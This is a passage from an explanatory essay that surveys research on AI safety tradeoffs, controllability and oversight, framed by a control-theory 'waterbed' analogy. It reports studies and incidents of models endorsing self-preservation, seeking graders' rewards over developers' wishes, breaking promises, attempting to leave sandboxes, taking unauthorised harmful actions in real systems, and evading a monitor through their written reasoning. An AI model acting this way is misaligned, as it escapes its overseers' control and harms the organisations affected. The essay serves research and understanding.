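For example, with two chosen layers whose drifts are 3 and −1, the penalty would be 0.5 × (9 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Because the drifts are squared, drift in either direction increases the penalty.

The smaller model has 36 layers. When Zhu and colleagues penalised only layers 20 and 21, the average size of the drift in the next five layers grew to 2.8 times its original value. A penalty on layers 20 to 26 almost eliminated the average drift in those layers but did not change it in later ones. Only a penalty on 14 layers also brought the average drift in the later layers close to zero.

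| Layers penalised | Average drift, layers 20–26 | Average drift, layers 27–35 | Harmful answers (%) | Safety knowledge test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reasoning training | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 69.1 |
| None | −0.01 | −2.81 | 20.3 | 57.9 |
| 20–21 | −0.94 | −5.37 | 14.3 | 46.0 |
| 20–26 | 0.09 | −3.01 | 18.7 | 62.8 |
| 19–32 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 10.0 | 69.6 |

The near-zero average with no penalty is misleading, because some layers drifted one way and some the other.

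In the larger model, the drift did not move elsewhere. A penalty on five of its 28 layers cut the average drift in the next five by 99 per cent, from −15.91 to −0.09, and reduced harmful answers to 11.3 per cent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to how the drift arose. In the larger model, the drift ran in the same direction from the penalised layers onwards, and they conclude that those layers were its source. This explanation fits the next five layers but not the last three, where the average drift stayed at about −104 with or without the penalty. In the smaller model, the later layers drifted in both directions and about 12 times as far as the layers covered by the first penalty, which suggests that much of their drift arose independently.

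Widening the penalty did not always help. When the researchers extended the larger model's penalty to nine layers, harmful answers rose again to 19.3 per cent, and drift in the first unpenalised layer grew from −2.66 to −5.90. That was still far less than the drift of −19.30 in that layer with no penalty.

Drift can therefore move to other layers when a penalty covers too few layers or the wrong ones, but a well-chosen penalty reduced it across ten layers of the larger model and barely changed it in the last three. Drift is an internal measurement and an imperfect guide to harm. In the experiment where it rose to 2.8 times its original level, harmful answers fell by 6 points while the score for safety knowledge dropped by 12. The successful penalties may have weakened reasoning somewhat. Compared with training without a penalty, scores on graduate-level science questions were 2.7 points lower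 for the smaller model and 4.4 points lower for the larger one, although the larger model did better on both competition mathematics tests.

The smaller model's recovery was also incomplete, but its rate of harmful answers does not show this because the automated judge saw only final answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the model's answers safe, but not the reasoning it wrote before them. The reverse can happen when developers penalise the visible reasoning itself. Training may then remove the signs of bad behaviour but not the behaviour, which makes the reasoning less informative.

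### Noise, fog and contrast

The closest literal parallel to the waterbed effect comes from older work on image classifiers, where researchers measured sensitivity by frequency, as control engineers do. In an image, frequency is how quickly brightness changes across it. Fine grain is mostly high-frequency, while fog and contrast changes alter broad areas and are mostly low-frequency.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) set out to explain a puzzling result from Nicolas Ford and colleagues. Adversarial training, which protects a classifier against small malicious changes to an image, made it better at handling noise but much worse at handling other disturbances. Under the most severe change of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66 to 55.29 per cent. Adding random noise to the training images had similar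 effects.

Yin and colleagues added single-frequency patterns to test images and recorded how often each classifier failed. The ordinary classifier was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of special training made it much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones. The ordinary classifier made fewer than half as many errors as the two specially trained ones when noise was confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies.

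A classifier that learns to ignore fine detail because noise corrupts it has to rely more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast disturb. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, the standard set of small photographs, averaged over five severity levels for each disturbance.

| Training | Unaltered images | Speckle noise | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
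| Ordinary | 96.3 | 70.4 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| With random noise | 93.7 | 91.7 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 82.9 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 81.8 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 81.3 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 86.1 |

Training with random noise gained 21 points on speckle noise and lost 25 on contrast. The last row of the table is better than the first in every column, which counts against the conserved total that the first two rows might suggest. That row shows AutoAugment, which trains a classifier on a varied mixture of transformed images. It improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 disturbances and lowered it by 2.5 points on the other, pixelation. Yin and colleagues had removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture, so the classifier had not simply been trained for those parts of the test.

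AutoAugment did not improve robustness at every frequency, and Yin and colleagues advise researchers to look for new blind spots that their methods create. But nothing in the experiments suggests that the losses had to equal the gains.

Frequency did not explain everything either. When the researchers trained a classifier on artificial noise with the same mixture of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. If frequency were all that mattered, the training should have helped.

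### Values that move together

Side effects can also be shifts in a model's values, which need not be risks. *Value Alignment Tax* examines how strengthening or weakening one of a model's values affects the others. Besides the training experiments on Qwen, the researchers steered four models with two, four or eight examples in the prompt, targeting one of four values each time, such as security or pleasure. They then asked the models to judge actions in thousands of everyday scenarios and recorded how far each value had shifted in each scenario.

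The resulting tax is high when shifts in different values correlate across scenarios. It did not grow with the size of the intended change. Over the 48 combinations of model, value and number of examples, the change in the target value ranged from −0.18, a move in the wrong direction, to 0.83, while the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. One of the largest taxes, 0.14, came with a gain of only 0.02, and the largest gain came with a tax of 0.13.

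Such a correlation isn't necessarily harmful. If steering a model towards security also made it respect tradition more in the same scenarios, the tax would count that increase just as it would count a decrease. *Value Alignment Tax* treats every unintended change as a loss of precision. The measure is useful to a developer who wants to change one value at a time, but it can't show whether a gain in one value forced a loss in another.

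### Safety instructions that backfire

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, the forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI safety measures move risk from places where people look to places where they don't. Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment.

The first experiment put ten AI agents in a simulated residential facility, where an authority figure applied increasing sexual and social coercion over 15 rounds of conversation. Some of the agents were told to refuse to take part in harm and to protect the vulnerable. Fukui varied the number of agents given this instruction from none to all ten, and ran 15 simulations for each number in English and another 15 in Japanese.

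Fukui scored each conversation on an index of "collective pathology". The index put three measures on a common scale, then added the share of statements with private asides to the share with sexual content and subtracted the share with protective language. Giving the instruction to all ten agents, rather than to none, lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. Fukui attributes the reversal to the kind of protection agents offered. In Japanese, about 89 per cent of protective statements appealed to group harmony without naming a victim or a wrong, compared with 41 per cent in English.

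The Japanese result is fragile. The experiment was exploratory, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.92, so the true effect could be close to zero. When the authority figure tried to silence them, agents in the Japanese simulations also refused more often with the instruction (74 per cent) than without it (52 per cent), which is hard to reconcile with the instruction simply increasing harm. A later experiment with three model families found that the benefit in English was general but that the harm in Japanese depended on the model. In another experiment, with 16 languages, the instruction helped in eight and had no effect or did harm in the other eight.

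Fukui's evidence that risk moves out of sight rests on a second index, for "dissociation", which rose in 15 of the 16 languages. The way Fukui constructed the two indices makes this much less surprising. Let M be the scaled share of private asides, X that of sexual content and P that of protective language. Then

pathology = M + X − P,

dissociation = M + P − X,

and the two always add up to 2M. If an instruction makes agents more protective and leaves their private asides unchanged, dissociation must rise by exactly as much as pathology falls, even if the agents have become safer in every respect. The definitions themselves create a conserved total, much as a suitable choice of scale did for the toy designs A, B and C.

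The differences between languages still matter, because a developer who tests a safety instruction only in English may release one that fails in other languages. But the benefit in English did not cause the harm in Japanese. A developer could use the instruction in the languages where it works and write another for the rest.

### Safer systems, used more boldly

Risk can also return when people respond to safety improvements by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, and a company with safer models may release more powerful ones. In the best-known study, from 1975, Sam Peltzman concluded that American drivers had offset most of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no compensation, although it seems to be strong in motor racing.

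Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, sets out a simple model of how this could happen with AI. A laboratory chooses a level of capability, C, after others have done an amount of safety work, S. The probability that its system causes no catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as capability rises and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the laboratory receives C + k, where k is how much better it considers a world without AI than a catastrophe. The laboratory therefore maximises

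e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

Adding a little capability raises the payoff but lowers the chance of receiving it. The two effects balance when C = S − k, or at zero capability if S is smaller than k.

If k = 0, the laboratory regards having no AI as no better than a catastrophe. It then sets C equal to S, and the chance of survival is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, however much safety work anyone does. Some writers call this exact cancellation risk homeostasis. The chance of survival is conserved only if k is exactly zero.

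Now let k = 5, so the laboratory would rather have no AI than a catastrophe. The table also includes a version in which capability above 10 adds no benefit.

| Safety work, S | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 10 | Chance of survival, limit of 10 | Chance of survival if capability stayed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 10 | 5 | 61% | 5 | 61% | 61% |
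| 20 | 15 | 47% | 10 | 61% | 78% |
| 40 | 35 | 42% | 10 | 78% | 88% |

Without the limit, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. At S = 5 the laboratory builds nothing, because any system would be too dangerous, and it takes a larger gamble with each improvement in safety. With the limit, the chance of survival falls at first but recovers once the laboratory has no reason to add more capability. Trammell compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once they were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash. If k is negative, meaning the laboratory considers a world without AI worse than a catastrophe, safety work raises the chance of survival even without the limit.

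The chance of survival also depends on how effective the laboratory believes its safety work is. If S is 10 and k is 5, a laboratory that believes its safety work is twice as effective as it really is chooses a capability of 15 instead of 5, and the chance of survival drops from 61 to 22 per cent.

This displacement differs from a waterbed because the laboratory could have avoided it. When S doubles from 10 to 20, the laboratory could keep its capability at 5 and raise the chance of survival to 78 per cent, or double its capability and keep the risk where it was. Both options are better than what it had before, so the frontier between capability and safety has moved outwards. Survival becomes less likely only because the laboratory prefers to more than double its capability.

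Nobody has measured how strong risk compensation is in AI. Trammell suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have, but takes no position on whether compensation is large or small overall. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that compensation can occur only if companies are already holding back for safety, and doubts that they are. Trammell largely agrees about the present but expects this to change if future systems offer enormous benefits along with serious danger. Compensation may also take years to appear, so an early drop in accidents would not rule it out.

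Developers and governments can limit this kind of displacement without advances in engineering. Independent evaluations can correct a company's overconfidence in its safety work, and a rule can cap capability directly. In the example, doubling safety work lowers the chance of survival by 14 points without a cap, but would raise it by 17 points if capability were capped at 5.

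## Whether more capable models are harder to control

Capping capability is a blunt remedy, and developers would need it less if stronger models were as easy to direct as weaker ones. Researchers can test this by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same instruction and comparing how far each one's behaviour shifts. The size of that shift is the model's steerability.

### Steering a small model and a larger one

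Hoscilowicz ran this test on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The models responded to 76 written scenarios designed to elicit actions useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or copying themselves. Each prompt ended with a short instruction either to put the task first and preserve the ability to act, or to be transparent and comply with overrides. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each response proposed or endorsed self-preserving behaviour.

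Each size came in three versions: a base model with no training in following instructions, an instruction-tuned model, and a "thinking" model trained to reason at length.

| Version | Parameters | Self-preserving responses when told to preserve itself (%) | When told to comply (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 billion | 65.91 | 23.53 | 42.38 |
| Base | 30 billion | 60.00 | 25.35 | 34.65 |
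| Instruction-tuned | 4 billion | 71.83 | 4.23 | 67.60 |
| Instruction-tuned | 30 billion | 81.69 | 2.82 | 78.87 |
| Thinking | 4 billion | 81.69 | 9.86 | 71.83 |
| Thinking | 30 billion | 73.24 | 4.23 | 69.01 |

Changing the instruction cut the larger instruction-tuned model's rate from 81.69 to 2.82 per cent. The smaller model's rate fell to 4.23 per cent, so the larger model was no harder to restrain despite being more than seven times the size. The base models responded much less to the instructions, which suggests that instruction tuning affected steerability far more than size did.

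The differences between model sizes are too small to show that larger models are easier to control. The instruction-tuned models' percentages are consistent with 71 scored responses per test, so 2.82 per cent would be two responses and 4.23 per cent would be three. Hoscilowicz does not count a difference of a few points as a clear shift. The larger model also refused about 20 per cent of the scenarios when told to comply, compared with 6 per cent for the smaller one, so part of its good score came from declining the task. The experiment covered one family of fairly small models, one simple kind of intervention and an automatic judge.

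The gap is a poor measure of control. No model was tested without either instruction, so 81.69 per cent is not the model's normal rate. The larger thinking model was less self-preserving under both instructions, yet it had the smaller gap. The larger instruction-tuned model had the bigger gap mainly because it followed the harmful instruction more often.

### Who is steering

Hoscilowicz therefore distinguishes two kinds of steerability. Authorised steerability is how reliably a system's builders and legitimate users can get the behaviour they intend. Unauthorised steerability is how easily attackers can get behaviour the builders have forbidden. Only the first counts as controllability, and developers want the second to be low.

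A developer's ability to steer a model is hardest to separate from an attacker's when the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then retrain the model with the same techniques the developer uses, and an attacker can remove its refusals. The developer can't monitor the copies or take them back. Hoscilowicz suggests that if open models became vastly more capable and stayed this easy to steer, large-scale misuse might be a greater danger than AI that nobody can control.

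Several proposals would weaken the link. Developers could try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model altogether, so that an attacker cannot recover it. They could release a version that stops working properly when someone retrains it, but then honest users could not adapt it either. Encryption could let people run a model without being able to alter it, but it slows large models far too much to be practical.

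For now, the usual solution is to keep the weights private and sell access. The provider can then watch for misuse and update its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and cyberattacks. The provider of an open model could not have cut off those users. The strength of the link between the two kinds of steerability therefore depends heavily on who holds the weights, and a company can change that without making the model less capable.

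### When the overseer is weaker

An instruction helps only if somebody notices when the model disobeys it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a deliberate flaw in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

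The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's rating is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

If the opponent is rated 400 points above the overseer, the overseer has a 1 in 11 chance of winning (about 9 per cent). Each model had a rating for general capability and separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in each game, because general capability may help more in one role than the other.

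Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight of a system 400 points ahead in general capability would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These figures already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still.

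Nesting works well only if the game already favours the overseer. Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general capability, and that the system is 400 points ahead of the overseer. If the game gives neither side an advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With one intermediate model, each step has a 24 per cent chance of success, but both must succeed, so the overall chance drops to 6 per cent. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, direct oversight succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, each step then has a 76 per cent chance, and the overall chance rises to 58 per cent.

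Capability also helps overseers. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved as their general capability rose, while their opponents hardly improved. In Mafia, both sides improved, but overseers improved faster. Only Backdoor Code favoured the opponents. Stronger models in that game were more likely to produce a flawed program that met the game's requirements, but they were no better at getting it past the reviewer.

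If overseers and systems improve at the same pace, control may get easier or harder. Suppose the system starts with a 400-point lead over its overseer in a particular game, and both gain 200 points of general capability. If each point of general capability adds one point of skill at the game for the overseer and half a point for the system, the lead shrinks to 300 and the overseer's chance of winning rises from 9 to 15 per cent. If the rates are reversed, the lead grows to 500 and the chance falls to 5 per cent. The danger comes from overseers falling behind the systems they oversee, as people may.

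These were games, and a model that plans an escape in a game may not be able to carry it out in reality. The estimates are better evidence about the direction of the effect than about the chance that oversight of a real system would succeed.

### Less consistent errors

A system with no opposing aim can still be hard to direct if it behaves differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into a consistent part and a random part:

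error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 13 on one run and 15 on the next averages 14, so its bias is 4, its squared bias is 16 and its variance is 1. Another model answers 6 and then 14. It averages 10, so its bias is zero and its variance is 16. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 6 per cent for the first model and 100 per cent for the second.

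They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on scientific questions, programming and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Difficulty explains part of this, because hard questions take longer. But even on a single question or programming task, the random share was larger in the longer runs than in the shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same.

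As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. Their errors on the hardest questions became less consistent or stayed the same, though this trend was noisy.

Random error can fall even as its share of total error rises. If a larger model's total error falls from 10 to 4 while the random share rises from 50 to 75 per cent, its random error falls from 5 to 3. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, so the larger random share is weak evidence that they were harder to control, though their remaining mistakes on hard tasks may have been harder to predict.

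Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the argument from incentives is somewhat weaker, because it assumes an agent that pursues its goal consistently. But accidents would still be a problem. Running a model several times and combining the answers reduces random error, but it can't reverse an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

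### Training that teaches models to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may also produce a more consistent error called reward-seeking, in which the model does whatever it expects its grader (the program that scores its outputs) to reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, in which a model earns a high score through actions its designers did not intend. A model that declines to cheat only because it expects the grader to catch it is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking. Testing can't reveal the reward-seeking in this case because the model behaves well during the test.

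In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure whether a model follows its grader or its developers. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. A model that follows its developers should be more honest in the first case, whereas one that follows the grader should be more honest in the second.

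The researchers applied this to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing (%) | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
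| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version was more steerable than the early one, but it responded to the grader and went against its developers' wishes. It kept its promise more reliably than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty. Developers relying on such a model have to worry about what it will do when it thinks nobody is grading it, or when the grader is wrong.

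A second test, on falsifying records, gave a similar result. The researchers also ran 14 tests on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across these tests, the late version followed the grader's preference more than the early one did, whether that preference conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The two versions differed much less on conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the late version had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

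This is the most direct evidence here that training for capability can weaken control, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, LessWrong, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, at least not enough for this method to detect.

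Safety training might also have changed o3's behaviour, though some signs of reward-seeking also appear in the training of finished models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about a grader. For Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training.

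### Why such traits spread

A trait can spread in training without anyone rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Suppose half of a model's responses involve working out what the grader will reward. Those responses succeed 60 per cent of the time, and the rest succeed 40 per cent of the time. The covariance between this trait and reward is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5. If training reinforces responses in proportion to their success, the trait's share rises by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. After another round it is 69 per cent.

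In the paper's toy experiment, a trait that correlated with success became more common although it was not part of the reward, and a trait that correlated with failure became rarer. A trait that no response showed could not spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to help developers identify the pressure that spreads a bad trait, so they can try to remove that pressure.

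Broad training may favour reward-seeking. A trick that works in only one of 100 kinds of task earns a reward in about 1 per cent of the training, while working out what the grader rewards may help in every kind. The essay *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. If real training works the same way, the variety that makes an AI more generally capable could also make it more inclined to seek reward.

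The same process can spread traits that developers want. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report that in *Beneficial Trait RL*, OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic scenarios and found broad improvements on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one 20-billion-parameter open model, which also became more robust to prompts that gave it a hostile persona. Their results on other models were much weaker, possibly because their training data were not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

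### Models that entered real systems

In 2026, several models took serious actions that nobody had authorised. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models were told to break into a practice target and that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

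In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident of its own and published an assessment of the models' behaviour. It had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The models did not hide what they had done, work with other agents or pursue goals beyond the exercise. But they were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that it was not, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

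Nobody had ordered these models to stop, so the incidents are evidence about how well people could constrain them, not about whether they would have accepted shutdown. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried several times to abandon the task but had no way to do so, which a better test environment would have provided.

Anthropic then tested eight models in simulations of such situations. One scenario was a security exercise that the model could not complete within the rules. In another, Anthropic recorded whether the model tried to leave its sandbox, the restricted environment it was supposed to stay in.

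| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (%) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Control did not simply get worse with capability across the eight models. Mythos 5.1, the most capable, never tried to leave the sandbox, and it took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5, though more often than Opus 4.6. The exact rates mean little, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the security exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only when they thought, correctly, that the situation was at least partly fake.

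A decision during training probably contributed to Mythos 5's poor results. Anthropic had trained two versions. One included a few early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked. The other left them out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The company had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, but later concluded that they were not particularly to blame and that removing them had been a mistake.

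Anthropic thus accepted less control in return for usefulness that it may have been able to get without doing so. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 a broader set of alignment exercises. That version's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This result fits the evidence from safety training that crude methods cause much of the apparent tradeoff.

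Oversight kept up less well. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Some of Anthropic's other safeguards would have blocked the attack, but one monitor would probably have missed it because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. More capable models may give more convincing explanations, and Anthropic expects auditing to become harder as models learn to recognise tests.

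### Rarer failures that do more harm

Average misbehaviour has fallen on some measures. Anthropic's two newest models in the comparison had average biased-reasoning scores of about 1.7 and 1.6, while most older models scored between 4.5 and 5.9. Attempts to leave the sandbox also fell, but severely harmful actions did not fall steadily. Other companies' models may not follow the same trend. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which METR, an independent evaluator, detected the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same setup.

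The possible harm from a single failure has probably grown. Anthropic judged the 2026 incidents more severe than anything in its earlier system cards, and it expects that misalignment in more capable systems could do more extreme damage.

Expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it causes. Suppose an older model fails once in 1,000 tasks and each failure causes 1 unit of harm. If a newer model fails a tenth as often but each failure is a hundred times worse, its expected harm per task is ten times higher.

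| Model and use | Tasks | Failures | Harm per failure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Newer model | 1 million | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Newer model, restricted access | 1 million | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Newer model, used ten times as much | 10 million | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

In this example, the newer model is more controllable, doing what people want 99.99 per cent of the time instead of 99.9, but expected harm per task still rises tenfold because each failure does 100 times as much harm. Growing danger therefore doesn't prove that control is getting worse, but control does have to improve quickly to keep the danger from growing. The newer model would have to fail only once in 100,000 tasks to do no more harm than the older one.

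The total does not stay fixed either. That would happen only if each failure became exactly ten times worse as failures became ten times rarer, and nothing in these experiments requires that. Developers can also reduce the severity of failures separately from their frequency. The third row of the table assumes that restricting what the model can reach cuts the harm per failure by 90%, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents. In Li and Lu's model, the difficulty of oversight likewise depends on how widely a company deploys a system. But restrictions rule out some useful work, and risk compensation could lead companies to loosen them.

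Tests may make a model look safer than it is. A developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to confirm with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. Average harm is even harder to estimate if a few failures cause most of it. Of the newer model's 100 failures, 99 might do 1 unit of harm each and the last one 9,901. A trial of 10,000 tasks would produce one failure on average, usually a mild one, so the developer would usually record about 1 unit of harm, when the true average for a trial of that size is 100.

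## Where the analogy with control engineering holds and where it fails

Even with a perfect record of failures, we could not tell whether they reflect a fixed total. Bode's theorem proves that such a total exists for every feedback loop that meets its conditions, so the strength of the waterbed analogy depends on how many of those conditions have a counterpart in AI.

Nobody appears to have published an application of the Bode integral itself to AI safety. The closest work borrows other parts of control theory, usually to argue that control is feasible. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (Millidge, 2025) considers recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. Millidge compares the hope of giving such a system perfect values at the start to launching a rocket at Mars and never correcting its course. Millidge proposes measuring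 and correcting errors along the way, as engineers do, with tests as the sensors and training to make the corrections. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy objected that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, which leaves control theory as "a framework at best".

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) also argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* is more pessimistic, arguing that safe effects require feedback loops but that nobody can fully measure or model an AI system's interactions with the world. None of these works identifies a conserved total.

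### A linear loop that does not change

Language models are nonlinear, but a linear approximation can describe small corrections to them. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) studies a controller that steers a model as it generates text. After each token (a word or part of one), the controller uses the model's internal state to set how strongly it steers the next one. The paper proves that this feedback loop stabilizes if the controller is not too strong, but only for a linear approximation, not for the full process of generating text.

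A simplified loop of this kind does show the waterbed effect. Suppose 80 per cent of any deviation carries over to the next token, and the controller subtracts the whole current deviation. Each deviation is then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 times the last one, plus any new disturbance. Steering cuts the effect of a constant disturbance to a sixth but multiplies the effect of one that changes sign at every token by 2.25. The logarithm of this factor, called the sensitivity, averages zero over all frequencies, as Bode's theorem for digital loops requires. The tradeoff is between slow and fast errors in the same measured quantity, and the model's capability does not enter the calculation.

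The approximation is least reliable for large deviations, which are the dangerous ones. A released model's tasks and tools also change over time, even when its parameters stay fixed between updates. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* proves a limit on how quickly a model's probability of shutting down can fall when its environment changes slightly. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) leaves open when the loop stays stable for agents that learn as they work.

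### One error in one unit

The sensitivity function S compares an error with feedback to the same error without it, so the unit cancels. This also works for a loop with several outputs. Emami-Naeini and de Roover prove a version of the theorem in which S is a matrix and the integral uses its determinant. If the outputs do not interact, the determinant is the product of their separate sensitivities. Feedback could then halve one error and double another at the same frequency without changing the integral.

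A researcher could come closest to applying Bode's theorem to displacement between different AI risks by dividing each risk score after a defence by the score before it, taking logarithms and adding them up. The units would then no longer matter. But every score fell when Meng and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation to the larger Llama model, so this total would have fallen too.

Another candidate is information. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) argues that the signals people use to monitor AI lack a common scale. It proposes measuring how much information a system's observations, actions and outcomes share, as a fraction of all the information in the loop. This measure could help an overseer notice that a system has stopped behaving predictably. It is less useful for adding up harm, because the same one-bit difference could be harmless between two spellings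 of a word but dangerous between two doses of a drug.

### A plant that stays fixed

Bode's total is the same for every controller only because the plant stays the same, whereas AI developers change the plant when they train it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the example of an intelligence agency whose AI agent flags bomb threats in private chats. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged messages, and if they find mistakes, they can fine-tune the agent, which changes the plant.

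A different plant can have a much better total. Khammash points out that a vehicle steered by its rear wheels first moves slightly the wrong way when it turns, which makes it hard to control at speed. No driver can remove that limit, but a manufacturer can by building the vehicle to steer with its front wheels. Forklift trucks can use rear-wheel steering because they move slowly. Similarly, a limit on overseeing one trained model does not restrict what a differently trained model could achieve.

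The plant is fixed for some people, though. A company that rents access to a model usually can't retrain it, and neither can a supervisor in the middle of a task. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that attackers can construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, and concludes that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. This limits one kind of controller, but developers who can change the model's internals have other options.

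Training doesn't give developers complete freedom over how a model behaves. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work on "elasticity", the tendency of aligned models to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. Further training can undo alignment far more easily than it undoes pretraining.

### Advance information and limited bandwidth

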